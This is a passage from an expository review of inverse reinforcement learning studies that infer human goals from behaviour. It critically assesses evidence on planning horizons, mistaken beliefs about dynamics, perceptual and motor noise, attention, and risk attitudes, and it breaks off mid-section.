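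For every required depth from 1 to 8, the planner with exactly that depth was most often the best match. A planner that adjusted its depth to the puzzle described people better than any planner with a fixed depth.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a planner that is too shallow fails by definition. Anyone who collects all the gems at the first attempt will look like a planner of at least the required depth. The comparison with deeper planners is more important, and its result depends on how the model treats errors. When the researchers added random errors to the planners, they could no longer distinguish adjustable depth from a fixed depth of 8. No puzzle had more than eight gems, so a depth-8 planner always plans the complete route, and people who did the same but sometimes made errors might have produced these data.

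The puzzles also provide a rare test of whether people make large errors less often than small ones, as maximum causal entropy models predict. Eluchans and colleagues compared a softmax planner with one that usually follows its plan but sometimes moves at random. The second planner fitted better in all the puzzles, and its best-fitting rate of random moves rose with the planning depth a puzzle required. This counts against the prediction, but the softmax planner compared partial paths instead of the long-run values a soft-optimal player would use, so it may have fitted worse because its values were wrong.

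Another finding is more favourable to the soft-optimal model. Between gems, people preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when a shorter path was available. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that this keeps options open. The soft value is also higher at points with several good ways onward, so a soft-optimal player could show the same preference without a special rule for avoiding dead ends.

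### A cut-off is not a discount

Discounting is the usual way to make a model short-sighted. It reasonably approximates a random horizon. If someone stops thinking ahead with probability p after each step, they consider a reward k steps away with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The reward's average weight is therefore (1 − p)ᵏ, the same as with a discount factor of 1 − p. The constant-p model in the box task uses this approximation.

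A fixed cut-off works differently. It counts every reward within the horizon in full and ignores everything beyond it. Suppose a walker has to choose between a path to a prize worth 1 and a path to a prize worth 3 that is two steps further away. One version of the walker ignores everything more than five steps away. The other discounts by 0.8 per step. At temperature 1, they choose the larger prize with these probabilities:

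| Steps to the small and large prizes | Cut-off after five steps | Discount factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 27% | 59% |
| 2 and 4 | 88% | 64% |

The walker with the cut-off switches to the larger prize once it falls within that cut-off. No discount factor γ can reproduce this switch, because someone who discounts prefers the larger prize at both distances if 3γ² is greater than 1 and at neither if 3γ² is less than 1. A researcher who saw only the choices made from further away and assumed no discounting would infer that the larger prize was worth nothing to the walker.

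Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, show that assuming the wrong amount of discounting can distort the inferred reward. They consider several people who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. For the maximum causal entropy model, they prove that if the assumed discount factors are wrong, either no reward reproduces everyone's behaviour, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one. In the second case the model fits perfectly, so the researcher cannot detect the error from the data.

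The problem may be less serious with more than two people. Yao and colleagues found that only a small set of discount factors then allowed any reward to fit, so the behaviour can help to identify them. This assumes that everyone is soft-optimal for the same reward and differs only in their discount factor. If people instead have cut-offs, or want different things, the discount factors that fit best may not describe how far ahead anyone plans.

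### Several horizons for one reward

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred rewards and planning horizons together from two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to reach the top of a map by crossing roads with moving traffic. They could go up, down, left or right, or do nothing. They gained points for progress and leftover time, and lost points for collisions. In the other, 47 people drove on a three-lane highway, choosing every 0.2 seconds whether to speed up, slow down, change lane left or right, or do nothing. An earlier study had already analysed the highway data with a full-horizon model.

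The new method extends adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which predicted best in the Shanghai taxi study. Kim and colleagues fitted it to each person separately:

1. Four policies share one reward, and each has its own horizon. The horizons are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the crossing and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps for the highway, where they correspond to 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.
2. Each policy practises in the simulator. Training judges an action by the rewards over the next h steps and uses a critic, a network that estimates long-run value, for what comes later.
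3. Another network learns to distinguish the person's actions from those of the four policies. Its output becomes the reward for the next round of practice.
4. After training, the researchers freeze the policies and fit a router, a network that decides how much weight each horizon gets in each state. They fit it to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible.

This differs from the horizon in the Google Maps study, which had little effect on accuracy. The modelled driver in that study still planned perfectly beyond the horizon.

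Kim and colleagues held back 8 of the 40 shared crossing maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing. The table shows log loss in nats, with top-1 accuracy in brackets. The last two rows are simple benchmarks calculated from the number of actions and how often people took each one.

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full horizon | 15.67 (54.9%) | 4.42 (62.9%) |
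| One limited horizon | 2.11 (61.0%) | 2.68 (65.4%) |
| Four horizons, weights fixed within an episode | 1.66 (61.7%) | 1.74 (67.5%) |
| Four horizons, weights set by the state | 1.58 (64.7%) | 1.51 (71.8%) |
| Imitation baseline | 0.95 (68.9%) | 0.62 (79.4%) |
| Same action frequencies in every state | at most 1.27 (41.4%) | 0.77 (79.4%) |
| Uniform guessing | 1.61 (20.0%) | 1.61 (20.0%) |

The state-dependent model improves greatly on the standard one, but in log loss it barely beats uniform guessing. Predicting the average action frequencies in every state does better on both tasks. On the highway, people did nothing in 79.4 per cent of the time steps, so always predicting "nothing" is also more accurate than the state-dependent model. As in Overcooked, short time steps make inaction very common. The model's accuracy on the crossing task is more impressive, because no single action there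 makes up more than about two fifths of the total.

### How much of the gain comes from the horizon?

The standard model's loss of 15.67 on the crossing task is far too large to come from a wrong horizon alone. The action it rated most likely was correct more than half the time, so most of the loss must come from the other cases, where it typically gave the person's action a probability of less than one in 100 trillion. A model can be badly wrong about how far people look ahead without assigning such extreme probabilities.

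To estimate the effect of overconfidence, one can average the standard model's forecasts with a uniform distribution over the actions. Every action then has a probability of at least 0.1, and the action the model rates most likely has at least 0.2. Given the model's accuracy, the loss of the averaged forecasts is at most 1.92 nats on the crossing task and 1.87 on the highway task. Averaging therefore achieves at least 97 per cent of the reported reduction in loss on the crossing task and 87 per cent on the highway task, without changing the planning horizon.

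The gain in accuracy is better evidence, because mixing in uniform guesses doesn't change the model's most probable action. But the models differed in more than their horizon. In one highway training run, the standard model correctly predicted 62.4 per cent of actions and a single 12-step policy predicted 65.1 per cent. Averaging the four policies with equal weights raised this to 68.8 per cent, and weighting them by state raised it to 72.0 per cent. The loss was 4.39 nats for the standard model, 1.53 for the equal-weight average and 1.44 for the state-dependent weights.

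Averaging helps even if the horizons don't reflect how far ahead people plan, because the average gives an action at least a quarter of the probability that any one policy gives it. The router also helps because the researchers fit it directly to the person's actions, much as they would an imitation model. A fairer baseline would combine four full-horizon policies, trained from different random starts, with a similar router. The researchers didn't include this baseline, so their comparisons can't separate the benefit of varied horizons from that of having several policies to choose from.

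It is also unclear whether the horizons measure foresight. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can give the same weights as a cut-off, but their policies still take account of what lies beyond the cut-off, because the critic estimates it. They point out that with a perfect critic, every horizon would on average lead to the same judgement of an action. The horizons produce different policies because the critic learns from limited practice. The better fit therefore doesn't show that people stop looking ahead after a particular number of steps.

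Kim and colleagues used questionnaires to look for independent support for their inferred horizons. On the highway, people with more motor impulsivity had a larger change in inferred horizon near other vehicles, with a correlation of 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for task score. However, this measure reproduced poorly, with correlations of only about 0.2 between training runs on the same people's data. On the crossing task, the relationship had the opposite sign and wasn't significant. More anxious people had horizons that varied less between states on that task, but the correlation of −0.30 weakened to −0.23 and was no longer significant after controlling for task score. The researchers' simulations also produced a correlation of similar size when the horizon didn't depend on the state. They suggest testing the measure with time pressure, which would be much more informative.

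The strongest evidence for limited horizons comes from rollouts. On the held-out crossing maps, people succeeded 52 per cent of the time. The standard model's success rate was 27 percentage points higher, the state-dependent model's was 8 points higher, and the imitation baseline's was 14 points lower, although the baseline predicted single actions best. The Minecraft study found a similar trade-off.

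### The inferred reward barely changed

Kim and colleagues also compared the rewards that the standard and state-dependent methods inferred for the same person. Across all actions in the states that person had visited, the two rewards had an average correlation of 0.75 on the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway.

Training is partly random, so those correlations should be compared with the correlations between repeat runs of the same method. Two runs of the state-dependent method correlated at about 0.80 on the crossing task and 0.87 on the highway. For the standard method, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.83. Switching methods therefore changed the reward about as much as rerunning the same method on the highway, and slightly more on the crossing task. The usual correction for noise divides the correlation between methods by the geometric mean of the two rerun correlations, which gives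 about 0.91 for the crossing task and 1.0 for the highway.

The method that predicted actions much better therefore inferred almost the same reward as the other. This is evidence that a model's fit to human actions can improve with little change in the goals it infers. The inferred reward could still be wrong, because the two methods could easily share the same mistakes. Both learned from the same actions with the same kind of reward network, and both added the same hand-set payoffs, such as a penalty for a collision, when training their policies.

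The game's scoring rules can't show whether the two inferred rewards are right, because nobody knows how much weight each participant gave to speed, waiting and collisions. Someone might hate being hit far more than the lost points justify, or enjoy taking risks. The correlation between the two rewards would be the same whether both were close to what the person wanted or both were wrong. If both were close, the full-horizon assumption did little harm to the inference, even though it predicted behaviour very poorly. If both were wrong, adding several horizons didn't fix the inference.

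Correlation is also an imperfect measure of whether two rewards express the same goal. Cao and colleagues proved that different rewards can produce identical behaviour, so two equivalent rewards can correlate poorly. Two rewards can also agree almost everywhere but lead to very different driving because they differ on a rare event such as a collision.

The inferred rewards contain more than the action frequencies. When Kim and colleagues grouped the crossing states by location and closeness to cars, both rewards were higher for moving up than for waiting in all ten groups, but people waited more often in six of them. This is what one would expect if people want to cross but wait for a gap. The result would be stronger if the reward also predicted how the same people crossed when the traffic followed different rules. Kim and colleagues treat the reward as a description of a person's behaviour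 in one environment and don't apply it to another.

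## Experiments on mistaken beliefs about what actions do

A person can plan a whole task and still choose badly because they are wrong about what their actions will do. A driver who has never driven on ice may brake as late as they would on a dry road and slide through the junction. They will brake too late at the next icy junction too, whereas the soft-optimal model would treat the first mistake as a random error and predict better braking at the second. If the driver is soft-optimal for the road as they believe it to be, their mistakes are predictable, and their braking still shows that they want to stop.

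Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a model. It changes one term in the equations from the first section. The soft Bellman equation now averages over the person's internal dynamics T̂, meaning what they believe each action will lead to, instead of over the real dynamics:

Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ T̂(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The softmax rule and the soft value stay the same. Unlike random error, a false belief tends to produce the same mistake each time the person returns to the same state. Laidlaw and Dragan saw this pattern in Overcooked.

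### Fitting beliefs instead of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning normally takes the dynamics as known and fits the reward. Reddy and colleagues did the reverse:

1. People perform several tasks whose rewards the researchers know. The researchers record the states and actions. They don't fit T̂ to what happened next, because that shows how the world works and not what the person expected.
2. One adjustable model of T̂ serves all the tasks, on the assumption that a person's beliefs stay the same throughout. Each task i has its own Q values, because its goal differs.
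3. The fit adjusts T̂ and the Q values together to minimise −Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s,a)², where δᵢ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation and ρ sets how heavily the fit penalises that gap.
4. The researchers then hold T̂ fixed and use it to infer what the person wants in a new task.

Without the penalty in step 3, the Q values could copy the person's actions directly and T̂ would have nothing to do.

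The method needs several tasks because unrestricted beliefs, like an unrestricted reward, can explain almost any behaviour. Suppose a player keeps pressing "left" when the target is on the right. They may think the buttons are swapped, or that "left" jumps straight to this particular target. More attempts at the same target won't show which they believe. But if the researchers move the target to the left, a player who thinks the buttons are swapped will press "right", while one who believes in the jump has no reason to.

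Another way to restrict the beliefs is to assume that the person only confuses one action with another:

T̂(s′|s,a) = Σ_b T(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

Here T is the real dynamics, and f is the probability that someone who chooses action a intends the effect that action b really has. This rules out beliefs in impossible moves.

Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on a 49-square grid, using simulated players with scrambled buttons. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets grew. The restriction helped when the scramble was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scramble varied from square to square. In another simulation, the player steered a sliding object as if it had no inertia, and the method recovered that belief.

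### Twelve people and a lunar lander

The human experiment used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between a pair of flags. Players had six actions to choose from, and each of the nine landing sites counted as a separate task. Twelve people had 9 to 18 practice attempts, then played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players.

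Seven settings govern the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these settings and modelled the players' beliefs by fitting a probability to each combination. Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings, so they also varied it alone. The players' actions were most probable if they were assumed to believe that the game ran slower than it did. Forces are weaker at each step in a slower game, which fits the researchers' impression that people played as if they underestimated gravity.

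This is evidence that a model with the wrong physics explains people's actions better than one with the right physics. We can't tell how well it explains them, because the comparison is between game speeds and doesn't include an imitation baseline. Players might also have habits that neither model captures.

Whenever a player chose an action, the assistance program used the inferred belief in slower physics to work out where the player expected the craft to go. It then carried out the action that would actually bring the craft closest to that outcome. For each player, the program used a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted rounds. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to the player's own unassisted rounds and got the same result.

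Players landed successfully significantly more often with assistance and crashed significantly less, with p-values below 0.0001 for both. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), give some idea of how different the game felt:

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
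| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

Reddy and colleagues can't compare the inferred beliefs with the players' real ones, so they treat the success of the assistance as a reason to trust the inference. That success is weaker evidence if the assistance would have helped players even with the wrong beliefs inferred.

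### Slow reactions would look much the same

A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), asked whether the errors came from failing to choose the right action in time rather than from false beliefs. The question concerned the grid experiments, where the players were simulated and the researchers had set their beliefs. It applies more strongly to the lander, where the players may have understood the physics well enough but been unable to keep up.

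A delay in reacting can look exactly like a false belief about gravity. Suppose a craft is falling at 8 metres per second. Gravity is 1.6 metres per second squared and the engine pushes up with 3.6, so firing the engine slows the craft by 2 metres per second every second, and it needs 16 metres to stop. A player who knows all this decides to fire at a height of 16 metres but doesn't allow for the quarter of a second it takes to react. When the engine fires, the craft is at 13.95 metres and falling at 8.4 metres per second. A researcher who assumes instant reactions will find that this timing is perfect for someone who thinks gravity is 1.07, a third weaker than it is.

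The success of the assistance doesn't show which explanation is right, because the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent. A slower craft is easier to land whether the player has false beliefs or slow reactions. Players also took 84 actions a minute with assistance, up from 18 without it, so they could evidently press buttons faster than they did alone. But they may still have needed more time to judge what to do when the craft was moving fast.

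Two other details seem to favour slow reactions, though not strongly. The fitted model was the same for each player as for the people before them, as one would expect from a limitation that most people share. Unassisted players also tended to disagree that their intended actions were carried out. Those who did had noticed that the craft didn't do what they expected, yet their play still fitted the slower physics.

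A cleaner experiment would pause the game before every action, which should remove most errors caused by slow reactions but leave those caused by false beliefs. Researchers could also stop the game and ask players to point to where the craft will be a second later. A control condition that slowed the craft by 30 per cent, without inferring anything, would show how much of the assistance's benefit came from the inferred beliefs.

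### From beliefs to goals

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether knowing a person's internal dynamics leads to better inferred rewards, but only in simulation. The simulated player moved around the grid with scrambled buttons and an unknown goal. The researchers inferred a reward from its moves, found the best policy for that reward and measured how much true reward it earned. Standard maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the player knew what the buttons did, and it inferred the wrong reward. It inferred an accurate reward when it used the internal dynamics learned from tasks with known rewards.

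This shows that false beliefs can distort the inferred goal. But the simulated player was near-optimal apart from its beliefs, and those beliefs were badly wrong. Another reviewer asked how the standard method would do if they were only slightly wrong, which seems closer to most people's situation in familiar surroundings. The lander experiment can't test this, because the researchers told the players what to aim for. A third reviewer suggested giving people a different objective in the same game, such as hovering. If the slower physics helped researchers infer that people were trying to hover, that would be direct evidence about human goals.

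It is tempting to skip the known tasks and estimate the beliefs and the reward together. A small example shows why this is hard. Two buttons lead to two rooms, and a person believes that each button leads to the room on its own side with probability p and to the other room otherwise. If the left room is worth R more to them, pressing the left button is worth (2p − 1)R more than pressing the right. Suppose that the temperature is 1 and they press left 69 per cent of the time. Then (2p − 1)R is 0.8, and at least three kinds of person would act this way:

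| Belief p | Extra value of the left room, R | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | Trusts the buttons and mildly prefers the left room |
| 0.6 | 4 | Hardly trusts the buttons and strongly prefers the left room |
| 0.1 | −1 | Thinks the buttons are swapped and prefers the right room |

Observing more presses cannot distinguish them. But if the researcher first puts a prize of known value in one of two otherwise equal rooms, the researcher can infer p from the choices, and then R from later choices.

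In the grid simulation, Reddy and colleagues compared their two-stage method, which learns the beliefs first, with a variant of a 2016 method by Herman and colleagues that estimates rewards and dynamics at the same time. The variant did better than a random policy but much worse than the two-stage method, presumably in part because the two-stage method had extra information from the tasks with known rewards. However, researchers who want to know what drivers or patients value can rarely set them a series of tasks with known goals.

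### What monkeys expect a cursor to do

Brain-computer interfaces allow a more detailed look at internal dynamics, because the experimenter chooses exactly how brain activity moves the cursor. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, worked with two rhesus monkeys that moved a cursor to targets using recorded activity from the motor cortex. The cursor's position and velocity, x, followed a linear rule:

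xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

where u is the activity of tens of neurons. The researchers assumed that a monkey has its own version of A, B and b, uses it to predict where the cursor is now, and aims straight from there to the target. They then looked for the version that made the neural activity most consistent with straight aiming.

The monkeys did seem to predict the cursor's position. They needed at least 100 and 133 milliseconds to respond to what they saw, but their commands pointed at the target most accurately from about where the cursor was at that moment, not from where they had last seen it.

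On trials that the researchers kept out of the fit, the aiming error was about 65 per cent smaller (70 per cent for one monkey and 59 for the other) when they interpreted the neural activity through the monkey's inferred rule instead of the real one. The monkeys were skilled and reached nearly every target, on average in less than a second. But when the cursor took a roundabout path, the monkey had often been aiming straight at the target throughout, according to the inferred rule.

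Golub and colleagues also simulated monkeys that had the correct rule but noisy neural activity. In these simulations, the inferred rule made the errors larger instead of smaller, so random noise alone is unlikely to explain the result. It is harder to rule out an explanation based on the fitting procedure, which looks for any neural activity that points towards the target. The motor cortex may carry such activity even if the monkey doesn't believe that this activity moves the cursor.

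The most important result for inverse reinforcement learning is that a version of the model fitted to the cursor's movements alone explained none of the errors. Someone who watched only the cursor would have attributed the errors to noise, and a soft-optimal model would have accounted for them with a higher temperature. Nearly all the human studies so far rely on behaviour alone. Such data may reveal a belief that pushes everyone's actions the same way, as in the lander game, but may not reveal subtler ones.

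### Noisy eyes and hands

People also make errors without any false belief about how the world works, because their senses and muscles are imprecise. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* that a maximum causal entropy model represents all this variability as randomness in the person's choices, although laboratory work can measure sensory and motor variability separately.

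The two accounts predict different errors. If the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, a soft-optimal person's action follows a normal distribution whose spread depends on how steeply the long-run cost rises around the best action, not on the size of the action. But real movements become more variable as the command to the muscles gets stronger. If the noise is 10 per cent of the command, a push of 2 newtons has a standard deviation of 0.2 newtons and a push of 10 newtons has one of 1 newton. A soft-optimal model with a single temperature would give both pushes the same spread, which would be too wide for the gentle push or too narrow for the hard one.

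Motor noise can also distort the inferred reward. Suppose someone has to move a distance of 10 with a single command u. They land at u on average, with a standard deviation of c × u, and pay a penalty for the squared miss plus an effort cost of r × u². The expected cost is

(u − 10)² + (c² + r) u²

so the noise has exactly the same effect as additional effort. If c is 0.2 and r is 0.01, the best command is 9.52. A researcher who leaves out the noise will infer an effort cost of 0.05, five times the true figure, and conclude that the person is lazy when they are being careful.

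A soft-optimal model can include motor noise in the dynamics, but noisy perception is harder to include because the model assumes that the person knows the state. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, instead assume that people act on an estimate of the state, which they update with each noisy observation. The researcher can see where the person's hand is but not where the person thinks it is, so the method keeps a probability distribution over the person's estimate. At each step it predicts the next movement, scores the prediction against the real one and revises the distribution. A misjudged distance can affect several movements in a row, so the errors aren't independent, whereas in the soft-optimal model they are.

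Schultheis and colleagues took the noise and the dynamics as given and inferred only the costs, from simulated and experimental data. This makes sense in a laboratory, where researchers often have good models of the noise and the dynamics. Straub and colleagues extended the approach to non-linear movements and to unknown noise. Their model also allows soft-optimal randomness in the person's choices, as well as noise in perception and movement.

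Straub and colleagues show the benefit of modelling what a person can see, using a problem where an agent sees better in some places than in others. People in such a situation may take a detour to get a better view, as when a pedestrian at dusk walks under a street lamp to check the kerb. If a model assumes perfect sight, it can only account for this detour as a preference for being near lamps, and it would predict the same detour at noon. Modelling perception let Straub and colleagues separate the effect of uncertain perception from that of the costs.

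### Drivers who leave things out

A person may also plan with an accurate but incomplete picture of the scene. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver attends to a set of objects C and acts optimally as if nothing else were there. The probability of each set is

P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + H(C) )

where V(C) is how well the resulting plan would really turn out, |C| is the number of objects, and H(C) is a bias towards or away from certain kinds of object, such as ice. The driver picks one set at the start and keeps it for the whole episode. Like the policy distribution for Overcooked, this applies the softmax rule to a whole way of acting and not to each action.

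The researchers tried to recover the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They could infer biases about ice and cones fairly well, but not those about parked cars, because drivers with very different biases about parked cars behave almost the same. According to the formula, if attending to an ice patch improves the outcome by 3 points, a driver with no bias attends to it 88 per cent of the time, and a driver with a bias of −10 almost always ignores it. If attending to a parked car prevents a loss of 60 points, even a driver with a bias of −50 attends to it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

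Banerjee and colleagues also fitted an inverse reinforcement learning model to 100 trips by a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the model the true reward and let the fit add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the temperature, the discount factor and a rate of purely random moves. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted model crossed one, largely avoided the other, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

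The researchers conclude that a reward can't always make up for a wrong assumption about attention, which is true of the small set of rewards they tried. But Cao and colleagues' proof implies that an unrestricted reward could have matched how often the driver took each action in each position. It still wouldn't have captured that the driver's actions during a trip all depend on one picture of the scene, and it wouldn't have predicted different driving after the ice melted.

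A larger test used ten recorded scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The other vehicles followed the recorded human paths, but a trained driving program controlled the main car. The researchers gave the program 215 combinations of biases and reliably recovered each one from 80 trips, or about 12 minutes of driving. Every recovered bias therefore belonged to an artificial driver, and Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on human behaviour to future work. People may be harder to fit, because a glance in the mirror can change what they attend to mid-manoeuvre.

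## Experiments on attitudes to risk

A driver may brake early because they wrongly believe that the road ahead is icy, or because they know the odds exactly but find even a small chance of a crash unacceptable. The soft-optimal model can't represent the second reason without changing the reward, because it weights outcomes only by their probabilities. Several groups have added an attitude to risk to the model, which usually improves its fit to people's choices. It is harder to show that the improvement has anything to do with risk, and one version of the model misrepresents risk even without this addition.

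### A model that gambles by mistake

Suppose a walker can take a safe path worth −2, or a gamble that ends in 0 or −4 with equal chance. The gamble is also worth −2 on average, so the maximum causal entropy model gives each option a probability of 0.50.

The 2008 version of the model works with whole trajectories. Extending it to chance events by multiplying each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of the events in it makes the model favour the gamble, even though nothing about the walker has changed. At temperature 1, the safe path has a weight of e⁻², or 0.135, and the gamble has a weight of 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁻⁴, or 0.509, so the gamble's probability is 0.79.

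This version also implies that 98 per cent of the walkers who gamble will win, when the real figure is half. Gleave and Toyer explain why no policy could produce such results. If a chance event has probability ε, no trajectory that includes it can be more likely than ε, but the non-causal model can give such a trajectory a probability close to 1 if the reward is high enough. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial, describes the same error as an agent assuming it has some influence over chance. Holding the chance probabilities at their real values and letting only the policy vary corrects the error and restores the ordinary average over next states. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this change as removing a bonus that the older, non-causal model gave for randomness in the environment itself.

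A researcher who fitted the non-causal version to walkers who split evenly would have to add a penalty of about 1.3 to the gamble, and might conclude that the walkers were risk-averse. Researchers therefore need to state which version they tested before they attribute a misfit to people's behaviour. The risk-neutral baselines in the human experiments below average over outcomes first, so they don't have this problem.

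### Two ways to describe caution

A coherent risk measure is a rule ρ that turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number and meets four conditions:

- If Z never costs more than Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- Adding a certain cost a to Z adds a to ρ(Z).
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies ρ(Z) by the same number.
- ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′), so combining two risks never makes them worse than they are separately.

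Every such rule amounts to taking the worst average cost over some set P of probability distributions, called the risk envelope:

ρ(Z) = max over q in P of E_q[Z]

If P holds only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral. If it holds every distribution, only the worst outcome matters to them. A common rule in between, conditional value-at-risk, uses the average cost of the worst cases, such as the worst 80 per cent. For the walker's gamble, that average is (0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.8 = 2.5. A walker who uses this rule acts as if the bad outcome had a probability of 0.625, and at temperature 1 takes the gamble 38 per cent of the time.

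Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, changes both the outcomes and the probabilities. An outcome R, measured from a reference point, has the value

v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^β for losses

and a gain with probability p gets the weight

w(p) = p^γ / ( p^γ + (1 − p)^γ )^(1/γ).

The weighting function for losses has the same form but its own exponent. When α and β are below 1, each extra unit gained or lost matters less as the total grows. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains. A γ below 1 exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. With γ at 0.67, a 5 per cent chance counts as about 12 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as about 84 per cent. If α is 1, a 5 per cent chance of winning 25 is then worth 2.9 instead of 1.25, which makes it more attractive than a certain gain of 2.

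### Following an erratic car

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues had ten people use a joystick to drive behind an erratic lead car, and inferred each person's risk envelope from about a minute of driving. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) repeated the task with ten people in a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lane, with probability 0.1. The drivers had to follow as closely as they could without colliding, and the paper describes no incentive beyond that instruction.

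The risk-sensitive model has eight parameters that shape the envelope and six cost weights that sum to one. The risk-neutral baseline has the same cost weights but averages over the leader's real probabilities. Singh and colleagues fitted both models to one minute of each person's driving and tested them on the next minute. The risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted distance to the leader for all ten drivers, by 2.6 to 22.0 per cent, and by 10.6 per cent on average.

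This is a real improvement on held-out data, but it may not reflect attitudes to risk. Singh and colleagues expected the improvement mainly in the distance to the leader, because braking was the main danger. Yet the error in sideways position also fell, by 11.0 per cent on average. For the driver they describe as risk-neutral, the error fell by 2.6 per cent in distance and 12.0 per cent in sideways position. The sideways errors were already small, at 0.19 to 0.42 metres, but we would expect this pattern if part of the improvement came simply from having eight more parameters.

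False beliefs are another possible explanation, because nobody told the drivers the probabilities of the leader's actions. The largest gain came from a driver who stayed about six car lengths back. In this driver's envelope, the probability of braking ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85, but the true value was 0.3. The range for someone who knew the true probabilities and averaged over the worst cases would include 0.3, so this looks at least partly like a false belief. Another driver's envelope had a very low probability of braking but a wide range for acceleration, which is hard to interpret as fear of a crash, since a leader who accelerates moves away. A risk-neutral baseline with freely fitted probabilities would have shown whether false beliefs alone could explain the drivers' caution, with only three extra parameters.

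The choice of model did change the inferred goals. For the driver with the narrow gap between caution and confusion about acceleration, the risk-neutral model weighted falling behind 1.2 times as heavily as coming within collision distance, while the risk-sensitive model weighted it 8.5 times as heavily. The driving data don't show which set of weights is closer to what the driver wanted. By contrast, when Kim and colleagues varied the planning horizon, the inferred reward hardly changed.

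Tasks with several steps also raise the problem of how often the person reassesses the risk. Singh and colleagues apply the risk measure again at each stage, because otherwise a person's judgements could become inconsistent over time. Reapplying the measure compounds caution. For example, if someone counts only the worst half of cases and faces two coin flips that each cost 0 or 4, the flips count as a cost of 6 when judged as a total but 8 when judged one at a time. The attitude a researcher infers therefore depends partly on the length of the model's stages.

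### Yellow lights and falling towers

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) compared prospect theory with the softmax rule in choices where the researchers had set the payoffs. The softmax model has one parameter, the temperature. The prospect-theory model has six: the temperature, two exponents for values, two for probabilities, and the loss-aversion parameter λ.

In an online survey, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. When the chance of a red light was 5 per cent, accelerating had the better expected payoff, but most people said they would stop. A soft-optimal model cannot reproduce this at any temperature, because it never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half.

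The result contradicts the softmax rule only if people cared about nothing but the two fines. Many drivers stop at a yellow light because running a red one is dangerous and illegal, and the survey's payoffs account for neither.

In the other task, people built a tower of cups with a robot. They could choose a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable one worth 105 points that fell 80 per cent of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but most of the 50 people in an online version preferred the stable one. In the laboratory, ten people chose the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. They finished sooner when the robot used the prospect-theory model, although a robot that always expected the stable tower would presumably have helped about as much.

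The payoffs are so close that a tiny error in judging the odds can reverse the choice. The unstable tower is better only if it stands more than 19 per cent of the time. The laboratory participants learned the odds from ten practice trials, and anyone who tried the unstable tower five times had a 33 per cent chance of never seeing it stand. The participants' preference for the stable tower could be a sensible response to what they had seen.

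Kwon and colleagues report that prospect theory matched the choices far better in both tasks, but they fitted and scored the models on the same choices. In the online cup task, the models only had to match the share of people who chose each tower, and a model with six parameters can hardly fail to match one number. The prospect theory model was flexible enough to also fit simulated drivers who recklessly ran the light. The significance tests don't establish that prospect theory is the better model either. The test for the online cup task has 29 degrees of freedom for 50 people, which suggests that it counts the 30 sets of parameters drawn from the fitted model, not the participants.

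A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix does have held-out data. Seventeen people played two maze games, knowing there was a 5 per cent chance that the rewards differed from the likely ones. The researchers fitted each person's parameters to one maze and tested the fit on the other. Prospect theory gave the held-out moves a higher likelihood (p < 0.05).

Two of the choices show what the softmax rule misses:

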